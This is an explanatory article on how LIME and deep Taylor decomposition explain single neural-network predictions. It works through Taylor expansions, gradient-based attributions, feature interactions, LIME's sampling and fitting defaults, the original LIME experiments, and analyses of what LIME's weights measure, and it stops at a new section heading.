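# LIME and deep Taylor decomposition: how local explanations of neural networks work, and what they miss about higher-order structure

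## Local explanations, derivatives and interactions

LIME and deep Taylor decomposition explain a single prediction of a trained neural network. They assign a number to each part of the input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to represent that part's contribution to the network's output. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. Deep Taylor decomposition passes the output back through the network, neuron by neuron, to the input.

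The backward-passing approach is slightly older than LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. In July 2015, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of rules for distributing a classifier's output over the pixels of an image, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The choice among the possible rules was mostly heuristic. That December, five of the same researchers gave that choice a theoretical basis in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015), which showed that similar rules follow from the Taylor expansion in calculus.

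Much of what a network computes depends on combinations of features, which a list of single-feature numbers has no obvious way to represent. Stating this problem exactly requires only the derivatives of a function of two variables.

### Explaining one prediction

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour produced after training, without changing the model. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a review by Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), describes it as a second step that can be applied to any model, typically the best-performing one. Users therefore don't have to give up accuracy for a simpler model, but the explanation is separate from the model and may fit it badly.

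A local explanation concerns a single prediction, while a global explanation concerns the model as a whole. For a network that recognises barbells, a global analysis might search for the image that produces the highest "barbell" output. Samek and colleagues point out that such a prototype is of little use to someone who wants to know which features of a particular borderline photograph raised the output and which lowered it.

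One example of a local explanation comes from a small network that predicts the compressive strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. For one sample, the network predicts low strength, and the explanation is a bar chart with one bar per feature. Low cement content and below-average age account for the low prediction, and a large quantity of blast furnace slag partly offsets them. Each bar shows an attribution score (called a relevance score in the LRP literature), which measures how much that feature contributed to this prediction.

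When the features are pixels, the scores form a heatmap with the same layout as the image. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* gives a typical example, applying LRP to networks that sort tissue images into two classes. Each pixel's score is scaled to between −1 and 1, with red for pixels that favour the class and blue for pixels that count against it. A reader can check whether the red lies on tissue that matters for the diagnosis or on something incidental.

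Different methods can explain the same prediction differently, so it is unclear how far to trust any one explanation. Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ranking of the features. They trace many of these disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be absent.

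### The gradient and the Taylor expansion

Write f for the function that the trained network computes, with a single number as its output, and suppose that it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The derivative ∂f/∂x₁ is the rate at which the output changes when x₁ moves a little and x₂ stays put. The gradient is the list of these first derivatives, one for each input. Take the function

f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂

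at the input (1, 2), where its value is 7. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 3 + 2x₂, which comes to 7, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is 2x₁, which comes to 2. Raising x₁ by 0.01 therefore adds 0.07 to the output, and raising x₂ by the same amount adds 0.02.

A Taylor expansion rebuilds the value of f at x from its derivatives at some other point a:

f(x) = f(a) + f₁·(x₁ − a₁) + f₂·(x₂ − a₂) + ½f₁₁·(x₁ − a₁)² + f₁₂·(x₁ − a₁)(x₂ − a₂) + ½f₂₂·(x₂ − a₂)² + …

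Here f₁ and f₂ are the first derivatives at a. The second derivatives f₁₁ and f₂₂ each involve one input, while the mixed derivative f₁₂ is taken first in x₁ and then in x₂. The second derivatives form a table called the Hessian, with f₁₁ and f₂₂ on the diagonal and f₁₂ in the other two places. Stopping after the first-order terms replaces the function with its tangent plane at a. The second-order terms add curvature, and the dots stand for the third-order and higher terms.

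The example function has gradient (3, 0) at a = (0, 0), so the first-order terms of its expansion around that point sum to 3·1 + 0·2 = 3. The only nonzero second derivative is f₁₂ = 2, which adds 2·1·2 = 4, for a total of 7, the exact output. A first-order explanation from this point attributes 3 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, leaving 4 of the 7 unassigned.

Montavon and colleagues build their scores from first-order Taylor terms. They look for a root point a, a reference input at which f is zero, so that f(a) drops out and the whole output can be divided among the features. They omit the higher-order terms because most of these involve several pixels at once and are "more difficult to redistribute". They acknowledge that the scores may therefore not add up to the output, which would violate conservation. Their neuron-by-neuron procedure is meant to make the expansions simple enough to manage.

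There is also a practical reason to stop at first-order terms. For a 224 by 224 pixel image with one value per pixel, the gradient has 50,176 entries, but there are about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, each with its own mixed derivative.

The word "order" has two meanings in this literature. In a Taylor expansion, it is the number of derivatives taken, so ½f₁₁·(x₁ − a₁)² is a second-order term even though it involves a single feature. In writing about interactions, it is usually the number of features involved, so a second-order effect is a joint effect of two features.

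LIME uses no derivatives, but it also relies on a linear approximation. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) review the common attribution methods and find that each uses a linear model somewhere, because linear models are easy for people to understand. The plain gradient gives a model that is linear in the original inputs, whereas LIME's model is usually linear in on/off features.

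### ReLU networks and linear regions

A neural network is a stack of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs from the layer below, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. One of the most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise.

Weighted sums are linear and a ReLU has one kink, so a network made of them is continuous and piecewise linear. Its graph consists of flat facets joined along folds. A linear region is the set of inputs beneath one facet, a connected set on which the network's gradient is constant. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of the term in the literature that do not agree. One of their examples, a network with six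 hidden neurons, computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). It has three regions if one counts connected open sets with a single linear formula, and seven if one counts the patterns of active and inactive neurons.

Every second derivative is zero inside a region. At a fold, the gradient jumps and the second derivatives do not exist. A first-order expansion is therefore exact when x and a are in the same region, but it can be badly wrong when a fold lies between them.

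In deep networks, folds can be very close together. Samek and colleagues report that the number of jumps in the gradient can grow exponentially with depth in the worst case. When they ran successive video frames of a weightlifter through VGG-16, an image classifier, the gradient of the "barbell" output changed much faster from frame to frame than the output itself. An explanation based on the gradient at a single point is therefore noisy too.

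### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input, which is different from how much each input contributes to it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with an investor who puts x₁ and x₂ into two investments and will have 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂ in ten years. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor has put in $100,000 and $1,000, the first investment accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000.

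Multiplying each derivative by the feature's value gives the second kind of answer. This is gradient times input:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

It measures how much the output would fall if feature i went to zero and the function kept its present slope. The scores add up to the output for a linear function with no constant term, but not in general. For 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂ at (1, 2), the scores are 7 and 4, which sum to 11 although the output is 7, because both scores include the full value of the joint term 2x₁x₂. Sarpong and Commey write that the scores are complete only when f is linear. This is slightly too strict, because the scores also add up to the output in a ReLU network without biases, which is linear with no constant term on each of its regions.

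The gradient can also be zero at an input where the feature affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of the one-variable network 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2, both the gradient and gradient times input are therefore zero, even though the output is higher than at x = 0.

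Their remedy, integrated gradients, uses the slopes along the whole way from a baseline x′, an input chosen to represent the absence of any signal, such as a black image:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

It measures the average slope in feature i along the straight line from baseline to input, multiplied by the change in that feature. The one-variable network now gives x a score of 1. In practice, one approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, which takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations according to Sundararajan and colleagues. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property they call completeness. When the baseline output is zero, this is the same as conservation. With a baseline of (0, 0), the features in the example function get scores of 5 and 2, which sum to 7 and each include half of the joint term.

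That even split depends on the baseline. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey compute scores of ½ and ½ from the baseline (0, 0), but 0 and 1 from the baseline (1, 0), where only x₂ changes. Both answers are correct because they explain different changes in the output. Both gradient-based scores remain standard points of comparison. For example, *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on tabular data, ran them alongside LIME.

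### What an interaction is

Suppose that each of two features is either on (1) or off (0), as a word is either present in a sentence or deleted from it. The interaction of the two features is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

The expression is easier to read when regrouped as [f(1,1) − f(0,1)] − [f(1,0) − f(0,0)]. The first bracket is the effect of switching x₁ on while x₂ is on, and the second is the effect of the same switch while x₂ is off. If x₂ does not change the effect of x₁, the brackets are equal and the interaction is zero. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) gives a geometric interpretation in which the four values are plotted as heights above the corners of a square, and the interaction is zero exactly when one flat plane passes through all four points.

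A positive interaction means that the joint effect is greater than the sum of the separate effects, but the joint effect can still be negative. In an example from Tsang and colleagues, a network that scores the sentiment of a text has a positive interaction between "bad" and "awful". Each word lowers the score, but together they lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects.

For features that vary continuously, the same four-corner difference leads to the mixed second derivative. Suppose the corners are h₁ apart in the first feature and h₂ apart in the second. Dividing each bracket by h₁ gives an approximate slope in x₁. Subtracting the slopes and dividing by h₂ gives the approximate rate at which the slope in x₁ changes with x₂, which approaches f₁₂ as the steps shrink. *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning* (2020) defines the interaction effect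 as this mixed derivative. For a smooth function and large steps, the corner difference is the integral of the mixed derivative over the rectangle. The example function has f₁₂ = 2 everywhere, and the rectangle between (0, 0) and (1, 2) has area 2, so the integral is 4. This is the amount that the first-order expansion left unassigned, and it matches the corner difference, 7 − 3 − 0 + 0 = 4.

The correspondence breaks down for ReLU networks, as *Feature Interaction Interpretability* (2020) notes, because they have no usable mixed derivatives. For example, the mixed derivative f₁₂ of max(0, x₁ + x₂) is 0 wherever it exists, but the corner difference is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2 when each input takes the values −1 and 1. The interaction comes entirely from the fold at x₁ + x₂ = 0, where the function is not differentiable. The corner difference takes only four evaluations of the network to compute,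 and it is still used. *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* (2026) ranks pairs of features by averaging the absolute value of the corner difference over many pairs of inputs and reference points.

Two features are enough to show the basic problem. With more features, the four evaluations also require choosing values for all the others, and the result can depend on that choice.

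### Four example functions

Four functions of two on/off features cover the main cases. AND returns 1 only when both features are on. A single ReLU neuron with weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes AND as max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). OR returns 1 when at least one feature is on. XOR (exclusive or) returns 1 when exactly one feature is on. The fourth function is the average, (x₁ + x₂)/2.

| Function | f(0,0) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(1,1) | Interaction |
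|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Under AND, neither feature has any effect alone, so the whole output comes from their interaction. Under OR, either feature alone raises the output to 1 and adding the second changes nothing, so the joint effect is 1 less than the sum of the separate effects. Under XOR, each feature alone raises the output to 1 but both together return it to 0, so the joint effect is 2 less than the sum. The average is additive, meaning the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects.

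The table gives the values of OR and XOR only at the four corners, where each feature is either off or on. Many ReLU networks match these values but differ between the corners, which affects their gradients but not their interactions. When both features are on, AND, OR and the average all return 1.

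## How LIME builds an explanation

LIME only submits inputs to a network and reads the outputs, so it works on any classifier. Its explanation is a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate the network near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argue that an explanation can rarely match a complex model everywhere, but must at least match it near the input being explained. In their example, a model predicts flu from a patient's record. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can judge whether those reasons are sensible.

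### From the input to on/off features

A network's input numbers often mean nothing to a person. A text classifier may represent each word as a list of several hundred numbers, and a weight on the 57th would explain nothing. LIME therefore uses an interpretable representation, a set of on/off features that a person can understand regardless of the network's input format. For text, each word has one feature, set to 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is missing. For images, each feature is a superpixel, a patch of neighbouring, similar pixels that LIME shows or hides as a unit. The original input x has an on/off version x′, in which every feature is 1.

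LIME describes an image by which patches are visible and which are hidden, and this limits what it can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no list of patches can identify it as the reason.

### Altered samples

LIME next creates altered versions of x′ by switching off some of its features. For each one, the 2016 algorithm chooses how many features to keep, with every number equally likely, then picks that many at random.

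The network cannot take a list of ones and zeros as input, so LIME turns each altered list z′ back into a real input z. Switching off "not" in "the film is not bad" produces "the film is bad", which the network then scores. With a classifier, the output f(z) is the probability of one class, and LIME explains each class separately. After a few thousand queries, LIME has a data set in which each row contains one sample's on/off values and the network's output.

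Some samples are close to the original and others have lost most of their features. LIME gives each one a weight that falls with its distance D from the original:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

This function is the exponential kernel with bandwidth σ. A sample has weight 1 at distance zero, 0.37 at distance σ, and 0.02 at distance 2σ. A small bandwidth makes the fit depend on the nearest samples, while a very large one gives all samples almost equal weight.

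### The objective and the fit

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the model g that minimises the sum of two terms:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

The local loss L measures how badly g imitates the network f on the weighted samples, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In principle g can be any kind of model that people find readable, such as a decision tree or a list of rules. The 2016 paper uses linear models and measures the loss by the weighted squared error:

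g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + …

L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all the samples. The penalty is zero if at most K features have nonzero weights and infinite otherwise, so an explanation can use at most K features. K is 10 in most of the paper's experiments.

Finding the best K features exactly would mean comparing every possible subset. A text with 100 distinct words has about 17 trillion subsets of ten. LIME uses the lasso as a shortcut. This is a linear regression with a penalty on the total absolute size of the weights. When the penalty is strong, every weight is zero, and as it weakens, features enter the model one after another. LIME keeps K of them, drops the lasso's penalty and fits the weights again by weighted least squares. That last step has an explicit solution:

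w = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ ZᵀWy

Each row of Z holds a 1 for the constant term followed by one sample's on/off values for the selected features. The vector y holds the network's outputs, and W is a diagonal matrix of the kernel weights.

The time LIME takes to explain a prediction depends on the number of samples and the time per query, not on the size of the training set. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples. Explaining a prediction of Inception, a large image network, took about ten minutes.

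### Reading the weights

Each weight estimates how much the output changes when its feature goes from off to on. In an example from the repository of Ribeiro's LIME software, a random forest classifies newsgroup posts as Christianity or atheism. For one post, the forest gives atheism a probability of 0.57, and LIME assigns weights of 0.14 to the word "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP". The surrogate therefore predicts a probability of 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31 without the two words, and Ribeiro reports that the forest's actual output is close to this.

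Both words come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. The forest classifies 92.4% of the test posts correctly, so its accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

Subtracting both weights assumes that the two words do not interact, which is roughly true in this example. A surrogate that is linear in single words assumes this for every combination of words, and its weights do not show when the assumption fails.

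### Text, images and tables

Most people who use LIME run Ribeiro's software library, which departs from the 2016 algorithm in several ways. According to its documentation, the library selects features one at a time if the user asks for six or fewer. Otherwise, it fits all the features and keeps those with the largest weights. The final fit is a ridge regression, which penalizes squared weights and so pulls the weights towards zero. In the library's code for tables, of which Hugging Face's *lime tabular* is a copy, the kernel is exp(−D²/2σ²), the square root of the published formula. This is equivalent to using a bandwidth about 1.4 times as large in the published formula.

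*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) explains that, by default, LIME draws the number of distinct words to delete, from one up to all of them, and then removes every occurrence of each chosen word. A word that appears ten times is therefore a single feature, but users whose network depends on word order can switch to one feature per position. LIME measures how far each sample is from the original text using cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. For on/off lists, this distance depends only on the share of distinct words deleted. At the default bandwidth, a sample has weight 0.98 if a tenth of the words are missing, 0.50 if half are missing and 0.02 if nine tenths are missing.

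For images, LIME has to divide the picture into patches, called superpixels, and choose how to fill the hidden ones. *What does LIME really see in images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the defaults. An algorithm called quickshift groups pixels by colour and position, typically into about 100 patches, and LIME fills each hidden patch with its own average colour unless the user specifies another. The 2016 paper greyed out hidden patches instead. With the default fill, a patch of smooth white snow stays white when hidden, so the output does not change and the patch gets a weight near zero, even if the network relies on it.

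Unlike the text version, LIME's image version hides each patch independently with probability one half. With 100 patches, nearly every sample has between 35 and 65 hidden, so the surrogate mostly reflects how the network responds to images with about half their content missing.

The result is usually a picture showing only the patches with the largest positive weights. Ribeiro and colleagues show one for a photograph that Inception labelled "electric guitar" with probability 0.32, although the guitar was acoustic. The patches for that label included the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the mistake looked reasonable.

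Tables need more preparation, because a number such as an age or a price has no natural "off" state. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out the default procedure for numerical columns:

1. LIME divides each column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, so that each bin holds about a quarter of the values.
2. For each sample and each column, it picks a bin at random.
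3. It draws a value within that bin from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges, with the mean and spread of the training data there.
4. It records a 1 if the bin is the same as the original row's bin, and a 0 otherwise.

The network receives the drawn values, while the surrogate receives only the ones and zeros. If a wine's phenol content is in the top quarter, the explanation gives a weight to "phenol content in the top quarter" rather than to the exact figure, which is easy to read but loses information. A sample just across a bin edge from the explained wine counts as different even if its value is almost the same, while a sample at the far end of the same bin counts as identical. LIME also draws every column separately, so it ignores correlations in the data and can produce combinations that never occur, such as a very tall person with a very low weight.

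The samples for a table are not very local either. With ten columns and four bins each, the chance that a sample matches the original row in every bin is about one in a million. The distance here is Euclidean. The default bandwidth in the library's code is 0.75·√d for d columns, although Garreau and von Luxburg print it as √(0.75d). With the library's bandwidth, a sample that matches the original row in no column still has weight 0.41, compared with 1 for the original row.

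| Default setting | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "on" feature | The word is present | The superpixel is visible | The value is in the original bin |
| An "off" feature | All occurrences deleted | Filled with its mean colour | Value drawn from another bin |
| Samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | Cosine, times 100 | Cosine | Euclidean |
| Bandwidth | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75·√d |
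| Maximum features in the fit | 10 | No practical limit | 10 |

The text and image bandwidths are equivalent because the text version multiplies its distances by 100. These defaults have been stable for some time. The *Lime* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, showed no code changes between July 2024 and its last sync in May 2025.

### LIME on the AND function

The AND function, whose output at (1, 1) comes entirely from an interaction, has only four possible samples. Suppose that LIME draws each of them once, weights them equally and applies no penalty. The weight of the first feature is then the average output with that feature on minus the average output with it off:

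w₁ = (0 + 1)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 0.5

By symmetry, w₂ is also 0.5. The fitted plane must equal the average output, 0.25, at the average input, (0.5, 0.5), so the constant term is 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = −0.25.

| Sample | AND | Surrogate | Error (AND − surrogate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

At the input being explained, the surrogate predicts 0.75, but the function gives 1. The surrogate also predicts that switching off one feature would lower the output to 0.25, when it actually drops to 0. The weights correctly show that both features matter equally, but they make each feature appear to contribute 0.5 independently, when neither contributes anything without the other. The missing information is in the surrogate's errors, which an ordinary LIME explanation does not display. Each error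 is a quarter of the interaction in size, and the signs of the errors follow the pattern of the four-corner difference that defines an interaction.

Weighting the samples by closeness to the input changes the fit. If a sample's weight halves with each feature that is off, the four samples get weights of 1, ½, ½ and ¼. The fit then gives each feature a weight of 2/3, with a constant of −4/9, and the surrogate predicts 8/9 at (1, 1). As the sample weight of (0, 0) shrinks towards zero, both feature weights approach 1 and the surrogate becomes exact on the other three samples, but it is badly wrong at (0, 0), where it predicts −1. A narrower kernel improves the match at the input, but the surrogate still doesn't show that the features work together.

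The library's ridge penalty makes little difference at realistic sample sizes. It would halve the AND weights from 0.5 to 0.25 with only four equally weighted samples, but with 1,000 samples spread evenly over the four combinations, the weights are 0.498.

### The fit score

Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that a linear surrogate may fail if the network is highly nonlinear even near the input. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the samples and showing the result to the user. The library returns such a score, the weighted R²:

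R² = 1 − Σ π·(f − g)² / Σ π·(f − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the weighted average of the network's outputs. The score is 1 if the surrogate reproduces every output and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average. For the AND function with equally weighted samples, the squared errors sum to 0.25 and the squared deviations from the average sum to 0.75, so the score is 2/3.

A low score shows that the explanation is missing something, but not what. The cause could be an interaction between features, features that the limit K excluded, or, for tabular data, changes in the network's output within a single bin.

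A high score is not conclusive either. The library's fitting function, which TensorWatch copies in its `explain_instance_with_data()`, computes the score on the same samples used for the fit. It separately returns the surrogate's prediction for the original input, which a user can compare with the network's output. According to the documentation of ELI5, another explanation library, a good score may only mean that the generated samples were too easy and uniform. If the network gives nearly the same output for every partly deleted text, a simple model can match those outputs without capturing how the network treats the full text.

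### The 2016 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME first with simulated users and then with people. The simulations used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, which classifiers labeled as positive or negative. LIME drew 15,000 samples per explanation and listed up to ten words. They compared it mainly with a Parzen method, which approximates the whole classifier with a smooth function and ranks words by the gradient. They also compared it with a greedy method, which removed the most influential words one by one until the prediction changed, and with a baseline that listed random words.

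Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that relied on at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words LIME should find. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of them for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. The greedy method did about as well as the Parzen method on logistic regression but much worse on trees, because changing one word at a time often leaves a tree's output the same. LIME switches many words at once, which helps it find words that matter only in combination. However, the test only counted how many of the correct words LIME found. If a tree responds to two words only when they occur together, LIME can score perfectly without showing that they are connected.

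The next simulation tested whether explanations help people decide which predictions to trust. Ribeiro and colleagues marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. They scored each method's judgements by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale up to 100. Across four classifiers and the two sets of reviews, LIME scored between 91.8 and 96.7, the Parzen method between 81.7 and 94.3, the greedy method between 45.0 and 58.1, and random lists below 15.

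The rules of this test favoured methods that produce weights. For LIME and the Parzen method, the simulated user subtracted the weights of the untrustworthy words and checked whether the prediction changed. For the other two methods, the user rejected a prediction if even one untrustworthy word was on the list. A random list of ten words avoids all the untrustworthy ones only about 6% of the time, so the comparison with the Parzen method is more informative. On the book reviews, LIME beat the Parzen method by 12.6 points for logistic regression but only 1.9 for the random forest.

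Choosing between two classifiers requires more than one explanation, and a user has time to read only a few. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a procedure called submodular pick. It gives each feature an importance based on its weights across many explanations, then repeatedly selects the example whose explanation adds the greatest total importance from features not yet covered. This greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

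"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested the procedure on pairs of random forests whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points on the validation set but by at least 5 points on the test set. The difference came from ten artificial words that were linked to one class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. Over 800 runs, a simulated user who distrusted these words picked the better forest more often with LIME than with the greedy method. Submodular pick improved the results further, especially when the user saw only a few examples.

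The first experiment with people used the task of separating Christian from atheist newsgroup posts. Many of the strongest cues in those posts are accidents of the data. The word "Posting", for example, appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier on the original posts and another on a version from which they had removed many such words. They measured how well each worked on new material, 819 web pages per class:

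| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Accuracy on the usual test set is thus higher for the worse classifier. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who were not machine learning experts, saw six-word explanations of both classifiers for each of six posts, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Each combination of explanation method and post-selection method had 100 participants. Most participants chose correctly with every combination, and the share was highest for LIME with submodular pick. This is good evidence that word lists can expose a bad classifier when it relies on individual words that any reader can recognise as irrelevant. The experiment did not include a classifier whose faults lay in combinations of sensible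 words.

In a follow-up, Mechanical Turk workers tried to repair the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. In the first round, ten workers each produced a new classifier. In each of the next two rounds, five workers continued from each classifier, and the last round produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers had never seen those pages. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average. With submodular pick, each sequence of three rounds removed an average of 200 words, and at least half of the participants had chosen 174 of them.

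In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier of wolves and huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions.

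| Answer | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority vote whether each student had identified the cue. Before seeing the explanations, the students who mentioned snow also speculated about other patterns, and afterwards they were much more certain. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing explanations, so a second look at the photographs may explain part of the change.

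## What LIME's weights measure

LIME's weights come from random samples, so they vary from run to run. As the number of samples grows, they converge to fixed values, which one can calculate exactly for some simple models. A linear model is a good place to start because its coefficients show how important each feature is. If LIME distorts the importance of features even there, its weights for a deep network need careful interpretation.

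### The weights for a linear model

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, did this calculation for tabular LIME with the model f(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + b, whose partial derivative with respect to feature j is the coefficient aⱼ. They simplified the algorithm in three ways. They drew samples from a normal distribution with mean μⱼ in column j and the same standard deviation σ in every column. They used the kernel exp(−‖x − ξ‖²/2ν²), where x is a sample, ξ is the explained input and ν is the bandwidth. They also dropped the penalty on the size of the weights.

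They proved that LIME's weight for feature j then approaches

βⱼ = −aⱼθⱼ / (αⱼ(1 − αⱼ))

The weight is therefore the partial derivative multiplied by a factor that does not depend on the model. The constants in that factor describe the samples after weighting. A normal distribution multiplied by this kernel is again normal in shape, with mean and variance

μ̃ⱼ = (ν²μⱼ + σ²ξⱼ) / (ν² + σ²) and σ̃² = ν²σ² / (ν² + σ²)

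The new mean lies between the mean of the data and the explained value, and moves towards the explained value as the bandwidth shrinks. αⱼ is the share of this weighted distribution that falls in the same bin as ξⱼ. θⱼ is σ̃² times the difference between the densities at the bin's upper and lower edges.

These constants have a simple meaning when combined. The weighted average of feature j is μ̃ⱼ − θⱼ/αⱼ inside the bin and μ̃ⱼ + θⱼ/(1 − αⱼ) outside it. Subtracting the second from the first gives the factor in the theorem, so

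βⱼ = aⱼ × (average of feature j inside the bin − average outside it)

This is the average change in the output when LIME's feature goes from off to on.

The proof starts from the least-squares solution, (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ZᵀWy. Dividing ZᵀWZ and ZᵀWy by the number of samples turns both into averages, whose expected values Garreau and von Luxburg calculated. Because LIME samples the columns independently, the expected value of the ZᵀWZ average depends only on the constants αⱼ and has an explicit inverse. No entry of that inverse links two different features, so each weight depends only on its own column. The expected value of the ZᵀWy average can be calculated from integrals of normal densities. Finally, the proof bounds the distance between the sample averages and their expected values, which shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples.

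### How a weight can vanish

Garreau and von Luxburg tested the theorem on f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with ten features, eight of which the function ignores. They ran LIME 20 times with 10,000 samples and a bandwidth of 1. The weights were about 11.4 for the first feature, −4.1 for the second and close to zero for the rest. LIME found the right features and signs, but the first weight was almost three times the second in magnitude, even though the two derivatives are equal in size. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the size of the weights.

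Changing the bandwidth to 0.53 removed the second feature from the explanation but not the first. This follows from the formula, in which θⱼ is zero if μ̃ⱼ lies exactly at the midpoint of the bin, because the density is then the same at both edges. In that case the averages inside and outside the bin are equal, so LIME measures no difference between "on" and "off".

For example, take a column with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its third bin runs from 0 to 0.674. If the explained value is 0.5, the formula gives the following weights for a coefficient of 1:

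| Bandwidth | Average inside the bin minus average outside | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Positive | 0.13 |
| 0.69 | Zero | 0 |
| 0.50 | Negative | −0.11 |

A moderate change in bandwidth not only removes the feature but reverses its sign. The model is the same in all three rows.

The theorem covers only linear models, but Garreau and von Luxburg also tried a smooth nonlinear one, a kernel ridge regression trained on Boston house prices. When they put its partial derivatives at the explained input into the formula, the results roughly matched LIME's weights. This test used one model and one bandwidth, so it only weakly supports applying the formula to neural networks.

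### The error at the explained input

The surrogate also tends to give the wrong output at the explained input, even for a linear model. In the on/off representation, every input that shares all of ξ's bins becomes the same list of ones, so the surrogate can give only one value for that whole box. In the limit, this value is f at the average position of the weighted samples in the box, which is usually not ξ.

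In the example above, with a bandwidth of 1, the average inside the bin is 0.33 and the explained value is 0.5, so the surrogate is off by 0.17 for a coefficient of 1. Errors from different columns can cancel, but the method does not ensure that they do. Taking more samples does not remove the error, because the surrogate gets closer to the wrong value. When Garreau and von Luxburg repeated their two-feature experiment 100 times, the errors clustered around the nonzero value that the theory predicted.

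A linear function has no interactions, so this error has a different source from the errors on the AND function. A gap between the surrogate and the network at the explained input therefore does not by itself show that features interact.

### The library's default weighting

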